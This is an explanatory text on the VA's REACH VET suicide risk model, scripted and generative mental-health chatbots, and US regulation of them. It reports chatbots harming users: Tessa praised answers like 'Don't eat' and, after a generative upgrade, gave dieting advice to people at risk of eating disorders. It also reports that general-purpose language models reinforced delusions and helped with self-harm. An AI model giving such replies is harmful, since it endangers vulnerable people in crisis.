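The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a risk model called REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health – Veterans Enhanced Treatment) to decide which veterans to offer extra care. It has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*. Being flagged is mostly a benefit, and the worst error is to miss someone at risk. Welfare offices, by contrast, use risk models to decide whom to investigate, so a wrong flag mainly harms the person flagged.

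For its first eight years, REACH VET used a weighted list of 61 variables. In 2024, journalists used the published variables to argue that the model neglected women. The VA has since replaced it with a model that is probably much harder to read.

### What happens after a flag

Each month the VA scores everyone who has used its health care in the past two years, more than six million people, and flags the 0.1% with the highest scores at each facility. This comes to about 6,700 people nationwide, according to The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*.

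*Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes what happens after the model flags a patient. A coordinator at the facility chooses a suitable clinician, who reads the patient's record, looks for gaps in care such as missed appointments, and contacts the patient to discuss extra help. Patients do not interact with the model.

Most flags are for veterans the model has flagged before. GAO counted 351,234 flags for 98,814 veterans between February 2017 and June 2021, and more than 1,400 of those veterans had over 20 flags each. Clinicians decide whether to talk with a veteran again after a repeat flag.

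### Why 61 weights count as readable

The original model is a logistic regression, the type of model that the pneumonia researchers preferred to a neural network. With 61 variables, its formula is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₁*x*₆₁

Here *p* is the probability that the patient will die by suicide in the next 30 days. GAO printed all 61 variables:

| Category | Number | Examples |
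|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 9 | age, gender, marital status, race, region |
| Diagnoses | 14 | suicide attempt in the past month, depression, chronic pain |
| Homelessness | 1 | recorded in the past two years |
| Medications | 14 | opioids, antidepressants, statins |
| Use of health care | 20 | emergency visits, discharge from a psychiatric ward |
| Combinations | 3 | divorced and male, widowed and male |

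No single line decides a case, so this is not a set of IF-THEN rules. But most of the variables are yes-or-no facts, so each weight works like a small rule that adds or subtracts points. The combinations even have the AND of an ordinary rule. Suppose the model adds 0.7 for being male, 0.1 for being divorced and another 0.3 for being both (the weights are invented):

| | Male | Divorced | Divorced and male | Total |
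|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married woman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divorced woman | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Married man | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Divorced man | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Divorce raises a man's score by 0.4, which multiplies his predicted odds of suicide by about 1.5. It raises a woman's score by 0.1, which multiplies her predicted odds by about 1.1. Anyone with the weights could see this difference without any patient data, and could work out a patient's score with a calculator.

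Individual weights are harder to interpret because many of the variables overlap. The model has separate variables for a suicide attempt in the past month, the past six months and the past 18 months. An attempt last week counts towards all three, so its effect is the sum of three weights. Other variables, such as the number of days of outpatient care 23 months earlier, have no obvious connection with suicide. The VA warns that the variables are not a list of causes, and that a condition missing from the model, such as bipolar II disorder, may still predict suicide.

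### Comparison with more complex models

An earlier version of the model had 381 variables, which made it slow to run. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients*, looked for one with fewer variables. They used the records of 6,360 VA patients who had died by suicide and of a large sample who were still alive.

The VA's John McCarthy, who worked on the study, describes the method in slides on the programme (McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*). One procedure estimated how many variables the model needed, and another, the elastic net, chose which ones. An elastic net looks for the weights that minimise:

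misfit to the data + λ × (α × Σ|*w*| + (1 − α)/2 × Σ*w*²)

As in CORELS, a larger λ favours a simpler model. The first part of the penalty shrinks weak weights to exactly zero, which removes their variables. When α is 1, only that part remains, and the method is called the lasso.

Using 61 variables, the model identified about as many of the suicides as it had with the original 381. Kessler and colleagues also tried several more complex methods and found that they performed fairly similarly, and the VA chose the logistic regression. In the best of the complex methods, which adds up many small decision trees, the 1% of patients ranked highest accounted for 10.7% of the suicides, and the top 5% for 28.1%.

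*Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers after leaving active service* (2024) reported a similar result. A lasso model did as well as combinations of many models, except over the shortest periods. That exception could matter for REACH VET, which predicts only one month ahead.

### What the published variables revealed

The Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom that covers women's issues, investigated the model in 2024 and reported in The Markup that it gave extra weight to men who were divorced or widowed but not to any group of women. The model also had no variable for military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) or for violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among female veterans. About one in three women tell the VA that they have experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men.

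Anyone can check most of this against GAO's list in a few minutes. But the list has no weights, so it doesn't show whether "divorced and male" raises or lowers a score. That information came from Matthew Miller, the VA's director of suicide prevention, who told the journalists that divorce and widowhood predicted suicide in men but not in women. He also said that being a man, and especially a white man, was more predictive than clinical factors known to affect women.

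Miller's defence was that the VA had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, and had left it out because it was not among the most powerful predictors. This is plausible, but a variable can add little to predictions overall and still matter a great deal for women. In the simplest form of the lasso, a variable stays out of the model unless the number of deaths among people with that trait differs from the model's prediction by more than λ. Suppose λ is 10 (all the numbers are invented):

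| Trait | Deaths predicted without the variable | Actual deaths | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic pain | 475 | 500 | 25 (5% more) | included |
| Women with sexual trauma | 14 | 21 | 7 (50% more) | left out |

The model corrects a small error about a large group but not a large error about a small group. Software often rescales the variables before fitting, which partly protects rare traits. A separate model for women would avoid the problem, but it would have far fewer deaths to train on.

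A model can flag many people in a high-risk group even without a variable for that group. Veterans who have recently been in jail, in prison or before a court have a very high suicide rate, and the original model has no variable for these legal problems either. Yet *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reports that they made up 11.8% of the people the model flagged in 2018 and only 0.8% of patients. Other variables, perhaps homelessness or drug use, evidently identified many of them.

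The same VA-based researchers then retrained the model for this group and added four variables that clinicians had suggested, including family conflict and severe pain (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, 2025, *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*). With these variables, the predictions were very slightly worse. The experiment didn't test sexual trauma, so the VA could be right that it would add little too.

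### Whether the model overlooked women

The VA declined to give the journalists data on the people it had flagged unless they filed a formal records request, but some relevant figures were already public. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that women made up 7.0% of the patients who entered the flagged group between March 2017 and December 2018.

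For comparison, women made up 4.2% of the 2,842 VA patients in a study of suicides in 2017 and 2018. In that study, Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, matched each person who died with living patients at the same facility who had the same REACH VET risk percentile. If the score captured everything relevant, the two groups should look alike. They differed in several ways:

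| | Patients who died | Living patients with matching scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Black patients | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Patients with military sexual trauma | 4.4% | 6.2% |

At a given score, then, a woman was about half as likely to die by suicide as a man, so the model overstated women's risk relative to men's, even though it added points for being male. This is evidence against the claim that it favoured men more than the death rates justified.

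It doesn't show that the model flagged the right women. The lower figure for sexual trauma may arise partly because many of these patients are women, who were less likely to die at any given score. A better test would compare women who had experienced sexual trauma with other women with the same score. The figures also cover patients at every level of risk, and the pattern could differ in the top 0.1%.

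The VA was slow to run such tests itself. In April 2022, five years after the model's national launch, GAO reported that a study of its performance by age, sex and race was still under way and that another on possible bias had only been proposed.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suicide is rare even among veterans, which severely limits how well any model can predict it. Harris and colleagues applied the 61-variable model to VA patients in five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of about 6.28 million patients died by suicide, including 3.4 of the 6,276 the model flagged.

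The positive predictive value, another name for precision, depends on three quantities:

positive predictive value = base rate × share of deaths flagged / share of patients flagged

Of the veterans REACH VET flags, 0.054% die by suicide (0.00285% × 1.9% / 0.1%), or about one in 1,850. Even a perfect model would reach only 2.8%, because it would have to flag about 6,300 people when only 180 were going to die by suicide.

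Flagged patients were about 19 times as likely to die as other patients. The VA has usually presented this kind of ratio, called risk concentration, as evidence that the model works. But a model that flags 0.1% of patients and has a risk concentration of 19 flags only about 1.9% of the patients who die.

Flagging more people would identify more of those about to die by suicide, but each person contacted would be less likely to be one of them. The last two rows below are rough estimates that apply the results of Kessler and colleagues' best complex model to the 2018 patients.

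| Share of patients flagged | People flagged each month | Suicides among them | People flagged per suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,300 | 3.4 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 63,000 | 19 | 3,300 |
| 5% | 314,000 | 50 | 6,200 |

The model does better when the outcome includes suicide attempts as well as deaths. About 5.2% of the flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days, and they accounted for 14.5% of all such cases. Clinicians have a much stronger reason to call a patient when the risk is one in 19 than when it is one in 1,850.

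England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using models like these for people who have harmed themselves, partly because the models predict poorly. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* notes that this advice rests on a review of only two studies. Some experts would instead offer help, such as psychological therapy, to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm.

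### Whether the outreach helps

A cheap phone call to thousands of people could still be worthwhile if it saved a few of them. It is hard to measure whether the calls save lives, because patients enter the flagged group at an especially bad time, often after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay. Many would improve without any help, so comparing patients before and after the calls would make the programme look better than it is.

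McCarthy and colleagues, most of whom worked for the VA, used a method called triple differences. They measured how much flagged patients changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after it. From this they subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off. Finally, they subtracted the same difference for 2014 and 2015, when the programme didn't exist, using the people whom the model would have flagged. For completed outpatient appointments, the calculation was:

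| Period | Change in flagged group | Change just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | +3.94 | +1.53 | 2.41 |
| Before the programme | +4.38 | +2.36 | 2.02 |

The estimated effect is 2.41 − 2.02 = 0.39 extra appointments per person, or 0.31 after adjusting for age and sex. Flagged patients also had slightly fewer emergency visits and psychiatric admissions. Among those without a recent safety plan (a written list of ways to cope in a crisis), 16.8% got one, compared with 12.8% of the earlier group.

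The most encouraging result is an estimated fall of five percentage points in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt. But the estimate was only two points before adjustment for age and sex, and trends in the groups' attempt rates already differed slightly before anyone was flagged, so the fall may be real but its size is uncertain.

The evaluation found no fall in suicide deaths. About 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25% of the earlier group. After adjustments, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.07 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.06 to an increase of 0.19. So the programme might prevent up to about six deaths per 10,000 people flagged, or none. A follow-up analysis in 2025 again found no reduction in deaths, according to McCarthy's slides.

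Even if outreach prevented all 3.4 deaths a month in the flagged group, it would save about 41 of the more than 2,100 VA patients who die by suicide each year. GAO reports that the VA acknowledges in its own prevention strategy that targeting small high-risk groups cannot greatly reduce the overall suicide rate.

### The second version

The VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, according to McCarthy. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, the new model includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner but leaves out race and ethnicity. Other variables may still carry information about race, just as marital status carried information about gender in the census data.

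Leaving out race may not make this model fairer. The old model already overstated Black patients' risk relative to other patients with the same score. Unless other variables compensate, removing race could widen that gap and move some flags from white patients to others who are less likely to die. Overstating risk would burden Black people in a court or a welfare office, but here it would get them extra care, and some of the white patients who lost their flags might die.

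The published description of the new model is much vaguer than the old list. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises a study of the model that used data on more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The model had 650 predictors, including facts about the areas where people live, and used "advanced ensemble methods", which combine the predictions of several models. The summary reports that the new model identifies more cases, concentrates risk more strongly and performs equitably across demographic groups, but gives no figures for these results.

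The summary also does not list the 650 predictors or specify which models the ensemble contains, and it is unclear whether the VA runs the whole ensemble each month or a shorter model derived from it. If it runs the ensemble, REACH VET has probably become a black box. A reader with a list of its inputs could confirm that sexual trauma was among them, but not whether it raised anyone's score. In the old model, a reader could have checked this by looking at a single weight. An auditor of the new one would need access to the model and patients' records, and would have to change that input in many records and score them again, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model.

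As with COMPAS, the claim of equitable performance depends on how performance is measured. For a programme that offers help, the most relevant measure is the share of each group's deaths that occur among flagged patients. This would be very hard to estimate for women, because if they accounted for 4% of the 3.4 monthly deaths in the flagged group, fewer than two flagged women would die each year. Researchers could instead use suicide attempts, which are far more common.

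The data cover 2016 to 2019, and REACH VET was already running for most of that period, so some high-risk patients may have survived because a clinician contacted them. A model trained on their records could underestimate the risk for similar patients, as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma. The effect is probably small, since neither evaluation found that the programme prevented deaths.

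### What clinicians can and cannot correct

Clinicians can correct many of the model's false positives. A flag leads only to a review and a conversation, and the clinician can conclude that a patient's care needs no change. This makes a positive predictive value of 0.054% tolerable, which it would not be if a flag led to compulsory treatment. Clinicians can also find needs that the model wasn't built to predict. An official at one facility told GAO that REACH VET flagged newly diagnosed cancer patients because they were often in hospital, and that these patients, who were getting no mental-health care, benefited most.

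The review works only if staff have time for it. In March 2017, clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged patients. By September 2021 they were trying to contact 99%, and 89% of the attempts succeeded, according to McCarthy. But in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, some coordinators said that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with people who did not respond.

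Clinicians may also be reviewing many people who least need a review. Officials at all seven facilities GAO visited said they already knew most of the flagged patients. The VA has proposed combining the score with signs that a patient is dropping out of care. Ronald Kessler, who led the 2017 study, told Government Executive that applying a model only to recently hospitalised patients would reach three times as many of the people who later die by suicide, with the same effort.

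None of this helps the people the model misses, because nobody receives their names. A clinician can overrule a flag after reading the record, but nothing similar prompts them to question the absence of a flag, and a busy clinician might even find it reassuring. If the model systematically underestimated the risk of some group of women, careful review of the flagged patients would not correct the error.

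The VA has other ways to find these patients. It screens everyone in its care for suicidal thoughts at least once a year, clinicians can mark a patient's record as high-risk, and veterans can call a crisis line. These methods also miss many people. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients whose answers to a standard question about suicidal thoughts had not raised concern. Neither the model nor the screening covers veterans outside VA health care, who made up about three in five veteran suicides in 2019.

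Missed cases can be found only by comparing the model's scores with death records, as Harris and colleagues did. This comparison can show for which groups the model works poorly and lead to a better model, but it comes too late to help the patients in the data. Their study of deaths in 2018 was published in October 2025, four months after the VA had replaced the model.

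## Rule-based mental-health chatbots

A mental-health chatbot talks to people directly, often with no clinician involved, whereas the VA's model scores medical records and a clinician then decides whether to talk to the veteran. In a rule-based chatbot, people write the replies in advance and the program uses rules to choose which one to send. Two of the best-known examples, Tessa and Woebot, did well in randomised trials. Tessa went offline in 2023 after giving dieting advice, and Woebot closed in 2025.

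### How a scripted chatbot chooses a reply

A scripted chatbot works much like a rule list that runs again for each message. Suppose a chatbot has just asked what small eating goal the user wants to set this week (the script is invented):

```
IF message contains "suicide" or "hurting myself"  THEN start the crisis module
ELSE IF message contains "stop"                    THEN offer to end the chat
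ELSE IF message contains "no" or "can't"           THEN send "You can choose a goal later."
ELSE                                               send "Great! Keep it up."
```

| Message | Result | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Eat breakfast every day | praise | yes |
| I can't think of one | "You can choose a goal later." | yes |
| Stop skipping lunch | offer to end the chat | no |
| Skip dinner | praise | no |
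| I want to disappear | praise | no, and the user may be in danger |

A psychologist could approve all four outcomes in a few minutes, but could not approve every match between a message and a reply, because nobody can list every message that people might type. Adding keywords helps only partly. A rule triggered by "skip" would catch "Skip dinner", but also "Never skip dinner".

Longer conversations are harder to check. A script with 20 questions and three possible replies to each has only 60 replies, but they can combine into about 3.5 billion different conversations.

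Many chatbots use an intent classifier, which learns from example messages to recognise what a user is trying to do. It handles unexpected wording better than hand-written rules, but it may be a black box, in which case people can read every reply the chatbot might send without knowing why it picks one over another. Buttons avoid the need to interpret wording because users choose only from listed answers, but a user in danger may find no button that fits.

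### Praise for harmful answers

Researchers at Stanford and other universities wrote the script for Tessa, a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. An earlier online version of their programme had worked better with a human moderator, but moderators cost too much for a large audience. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the automated version, which had eight conversations on topics such as exercise, bingeing and the ideal of thinness. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

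The randomised trial had 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports that the programme reduced the women's concerns about weight and shape and showed some potential to prevent eating disorders.

Chan and colleagues also looked for mistakes in real conversations. Over six months, seven of them reviewed more than 150,000 messages, including 52,129 from 2,409 users. This took at most 60 hours, or about 1.4 seconds per message, so they may have missed some problems.

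The chatbot Tessa's script sometimes praised harmful answers. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident and offered to help her feel that way more often. When Tessa asked another user for a small healthy eating goal, she wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back.

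The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The reply to "Don't eat" became "Thanks for taking the time to think about this", which no longer praises the answer but still doesn't address the danger. They also used a classifier from X2AI that sorted messages into positive, negative and unsure, so that someone who expressed self-hatred could get a more sympathetic reply. The classifier also made mistakes. For example, when a user turned down a challenge with "No, sorry", it classified the answer as positive and Tessa replied "Great!"

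The chatbot Tessa gave misplaced praise because its script had a standard response for almost any answer, and its classifier was part of the remedy. The praise therefore doesn't support the argument in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that Tessa's inappropriate replies show it was never truly rule-based, though Chan and colleagues do call it a hybrid.

The researchers found only minor errors in the 26,305 user messages, about half the total, that were sent after they had made many of their changes. They recommended that developers keep reading transcripts even after a chatbot is finished, because any later change could introduce new problems.

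### Tessa's upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, later offered Tessa to the public. In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell posted on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to count calories and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer than she burned each day (Global News, *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice*). The chatbot also suggested weighing herself weekly and measuring her body fat with calipers. Such advice is common in dieting but can make an eating disorder worse. The psychologist Alexis Conason tried the chatbot and got similar replies.

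The researchers' script did not contain these replies. In a story carried by WYSU (2023), one of the researchers told NPR that the version they had tested could send only prewritten responses. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new responses. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the safety of the chatbot Maxwell used.

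Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Rauws said it was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said in the same story (also published by Michigan Public, 2023) that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. She told TheWrap that the agreement left "zero opportunity for generative programming" (*Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*).

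It is also unclear who was monitoring the conversations. NEDA said it learned of the problem on the night of Maxwell's post, at least five months after the upgrade. Either nobody was reading the transcripts regularly, or those who were missed the problem or didn't tell NEDA. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and Gizmodo notes that outsiders can't tell how many of them received similar advice.

NEDA first dismissed Maxwell's claim, then deleted its denial and took the chatbot, Tessa, offline. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that this happened less than a week after NEDA announced plans to replace its helpline staff with Tessa.

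The planned closure of the helpline made the fault more dangerous, though it did not cause it, since the upgrade dated from 2022. The researchers had excluded women who already had an eating disorder from the trial and given them details of NEDA's helpline. Without the helpline, more people with eating disorders would probably have turned to a programme that was not designed for them, and no staff member would have been in the conversation to notice bad advice.

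### Why Woebot closed

Woebot, launched in 2017, guided users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. In its first randomised trial, college students who used it for two weeks became less depressed than those given only information. The researchers had also expected Woebot to reduce anxiety more, but *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* reports that the results only partly supported their hypothesis.

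Woebot's maker retired the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that these requirements were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also given no guidance on testing products based on language models. This is the company's own account, but nothing in it suggests that Woebot closed because its scripts were unsafe.

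### A scripted chatbot against a generative one

Before the closure, Woebot's maker ran one of the few direct comparisons between the two approaches. In October 2023, it randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a generative version for two weeks. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, report these results:

| | Scripted | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Users' problems summarised correctly, according to the users | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
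| Average satisfaction score | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Average score for bond with the chatbot | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of active days | 9 | 10 |

The scripted version got nearly a third of the problems wrong, but it asked users to confirm its summary, so they could point out mistakes. Its users were about as satisfied as the other group, though the trial was too small to detect modest differences.

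In the generative version, software screened every message before the language model received it and every reply before the user saw it. Staff later reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. The true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 740, the 95% upper confidence limit when a sample of that size contains no failures.

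One poor reply broke none of these rules. When a user mentioned being hungover, the chatbot said that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Someone approving a script in advance would probably have deleted that line.

Generative chatbots have also done well in other trials. People who used Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, had milder symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not. But a person monitored every interaction and intervened when a reply was harmful or not evidence-based, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. The trial therefore tested the chatbot under human supervision.

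Some newer systems combine rules with a language model. In Unpacked, a telephone therapy service from the company Limbic, a hand-tuned decision tree based on a CBT manual selects the next technique and a language model carries on the conversation. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes a study of Limbic's technology in which 227 people each had one session with a human therapist, a language model alone or a language model inside Limbic's system. Clinicians who did not know which type of session they were rating gave Limbic's system an average competence score of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the language models alone, and also rated it above the human therapists. The competence scores do not measure whether patients get better.

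### Detecting a crisis

Chatbots of both kinds usually rely on a separate component to detect a crisis. Tessa's crisis module responded to keywords. Both versions of Woebot used the same classifier, which looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent attempt. If it detected either, Woebot offered a list of helplines. A vaguer message, such as "I don't see the point any more", might not meet these criteria.

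| Chatbot | Replies | Crisis alerts | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, 2019–2020 | scripted | 9 in 52,129 messages | at least one false alarm |
| Woebot trial | scripted | 13 of 78 users (17%) | none reported |
| Woebot trial | generative | 20 of 81 users (25%) | none reported |
| Wellness chatbot, 2026 pilot | generative | 8% of users | staff judged that none needed outreach |
| Limbic's system, 2026 | generative, with rules | not reported | F1 of 0.69 on 2,626 messages |

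The chatbot Tessa raised a false alarm when a user explained their decision to avoid negative talk about bodies by writing, "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" set off its crisis module, and the chatbot got stuck in a loop until the user left. The researchers kept the module anyway, in case it caught a real crisis.

The pilot's figures come from *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, which also reports that staff reviewed every alert within two hours. The alert rates are hard to compare because the chatbots had different users. Even the gap between the two versions of Woebot could easily be due to chance.

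Only Limbic's figure accounts for missed messages. If its detector's precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.69 means that it misses 31% of risky messages and that 31% of its alerts are false. If it instead catches 90% of risky messages, the same F1 means that about 44% of its alerts are false. People in danger may send several risky messages, so the detector would probably miss a smaller share of people than of messages.

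None of these studies tested scripted and generative chatbots on the same crisis messages. The two types may differ more in how they respond after missing a crisis. A scripted chatbot continues its exercise or sends misplaced praise, while a language model writes a new answer that could be much better or much worse. Two researchers told an FDA advisory committee in November 2025 that general-purpose language models had reinforced delusions and given dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

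Yara AI closed its chatbot over this danger. Its co-founder, Joe Braidwood, said that AI becomes dangerous when someone in crisis reaches out (Behavioral Health Business, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*, 2025).

### State laws on AI therapy

Since 2025, several US states have restricted AI therapy or required safeguards. The dates below come from *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

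| State | Main requirement | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI | May 2025 |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI that delivers mental-health care | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | August 2025 |
| New York | AI companions must refer users with suicidal thoughts to help | November 2025 |
| Vermont | AI may not deliver mental-health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
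| Tennessee | AI may not be presented as a qualified professional | 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | AI may not provide therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI may not provide therapy independently | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets licensed professionals use AI for paperwork and, with conditions, for client records. They may not let AI communicate with clients therapeutically, detect emotions or make independent treatment decisions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

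The main ban in Illinois covers any therapy that a licensed professional does not conduct, so a company could not avoid it by using a script instead of a language model. But the act exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A prevention programme such as Tessa might qualify, before or after its upgrade. Utah's law does treat scripted and generative tools differently, because its definition of a mental-health chatbot requires generative AI and excludes tools that provide only scripted output.

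In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to contest state laws that impede federal AI policy. Aldhalimi warns that the task force could target some of these state laws on mental-health chatbots.

### The FDA's position

The FDA treats scripted and generative products differently in practice. At the November 2025 meeting, an official said that existing device rules cover digital therapies that do not use AI and supplement usual care. Their makers must validate the software, analyse its hazards and run well-controlled clinical trials. Generative products raise further questions, such as how to design those trials. The committee's advisers hesitated to let higher-risk patients use such products without a clinician's oversight, RAPS reports.

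In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative medical devices, saying that they may pose "unique risks" compared with traditional software. The paper asks 26 questions but is not guidance, as Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out. The agency had received hundreds of comments by November. As of December 2026, it has no final guidance specific to generative therapy. In late September, its list of 1,614 authorised AI devices included no generative product for a mental-health condition, according to Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*

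Companies can still offer generative products to patients without authorisation through an FDA pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets them collect some of the evidence after launch. Limbic's Unpacked has been available this way to Medicare patients with depression since August 2026. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over treatment. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

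## Detecting stress and persuasion with rules written by language models

People wrote the rules for chatbots like Tessa, and algorithms found most of the other rules described so far by searching tables for useful cut-offs. A language model can also write rules for classifying text, using ordinary sentences to describe patterns in labelled examples. One such rule is that posts about avoiding other people suggest stress. Anyone can read this rule, but a program can't check it the way it would check whether a defendant has more than three earlier offences. These systems therefore also use a language model to decide whether a post is about avoidance.

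### How HypoGeniC writes and tests its rules

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called HypoGeniC, which most of the later work builds on. It has four steps:

1. The language model sees a few labelled examples and proposes a first list of rules.
2. For each new example, a program picks the rules with the highest scores so far, and the model predicts the label with each of them separately.
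3. The program updates the scores. If too many of the rules gave the wrong answer, it adds the example to a pool of failures.
4. Once the pool holds ten failures, the model writes new rules to explain them. The program keeps the best rules, old or new, and drops the rest.

The fourth step resembles sequential covering, in which each new rule deals with cases that the earlier ones left over. The score of a rule is:

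score = correct predictions / *n* + α × √(ln *t* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples on which the program has tested the rule, and *t* is the total number of examples it has worked through. The first part is the rule's accuracy. The second is a bonus for rules with few tests, and α sets its size. Without the bonus, a good new rule that failed its first two tests might never be tested again. The formula comes from research on how a gambler should choose between slot machines with unknown payouts.

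Suppose α is 0.5, and rule B is newer than rule A (the results are invented):

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after 100 examples | 60 of 80 (75%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Score | 0.75 + 0.12 = 0.87 | 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04 |
| Correct after 200 examples | 120 of 160 (75%) | 66 of 110 (60%) |
| Score | 0.75 + 0.09 = 0.84 | 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71 |

Rule B ranks first at 100 examples because its accuracy is still very uncertain, so it gets a large bonus. After another 100 tests, the bonus has shrunk, and Rule B's score better reflects its weaker accuracy.

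In an artificial test, the method found the hidden rule that customers buy shoes in the colour of their shirts. Real data were harder. Given 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, the language model Claude 2.1 wrote rules that classified 75% of new reviews correctly. With three labelled examples and no rules (few-shot prompting), its accuracy was 51%. But RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, reached 84% after the researchers fine-tuned it (adjusted its internal weights) on 200 reviews. In predicting which of two headlines drew more clicks, the best rules were right 64% of the time and the fine-tuned RoBERTa 49%.

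These figures somewhat overstate HypoGeniC's performance, because Zhou and colleagues report its best result across several settings. With 300 test cases, a gap of three or four points could also be due to chance.

### Rules about stress and persuasion

A follow-up study, *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), added published research to the process. For each task, the researchers collected up to ten papers and had a language model summarise them. In one version, the model revised its rules six times, alternating between the papers and the examples it had got wrong. In another, half of the final twenty rules came from the papers and half from the data.

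Two of their tasks concern stress and persuasion. For stress, they used Dreaddit, about 3,500 passages from Reddit posts that online workers had labelled as stressed or not. The model learned its rules from forums on anxiety, post-traumatic stress and domestic violence, and the researchers also tested the rules on forums about relationships and homelessness.

For persuasion, they used pairs of short texts. One text in each pair came from an existing collection, such as election debates or clickbait headlines, and the other was a language model's attempt to make it more or less persuasive. The task is to pick the text that human judges found more persuasive. Here are six of the resulting rules, shortened:

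| Task | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Erratic posting or changes of tone suggest stress | papers |
| Stress | Avoiding people or duties suggests stress, and tackling problems suggests none | papers |
| Stress | Personal struggles with mental health or addiction suggest stress | data |
| Persuasion | Rhetorical questions and direct appeals persuade | papers |
| Persuasion | Strong, active verbs persuade | data |
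| Persuasion | A clear call to action persuades | data |

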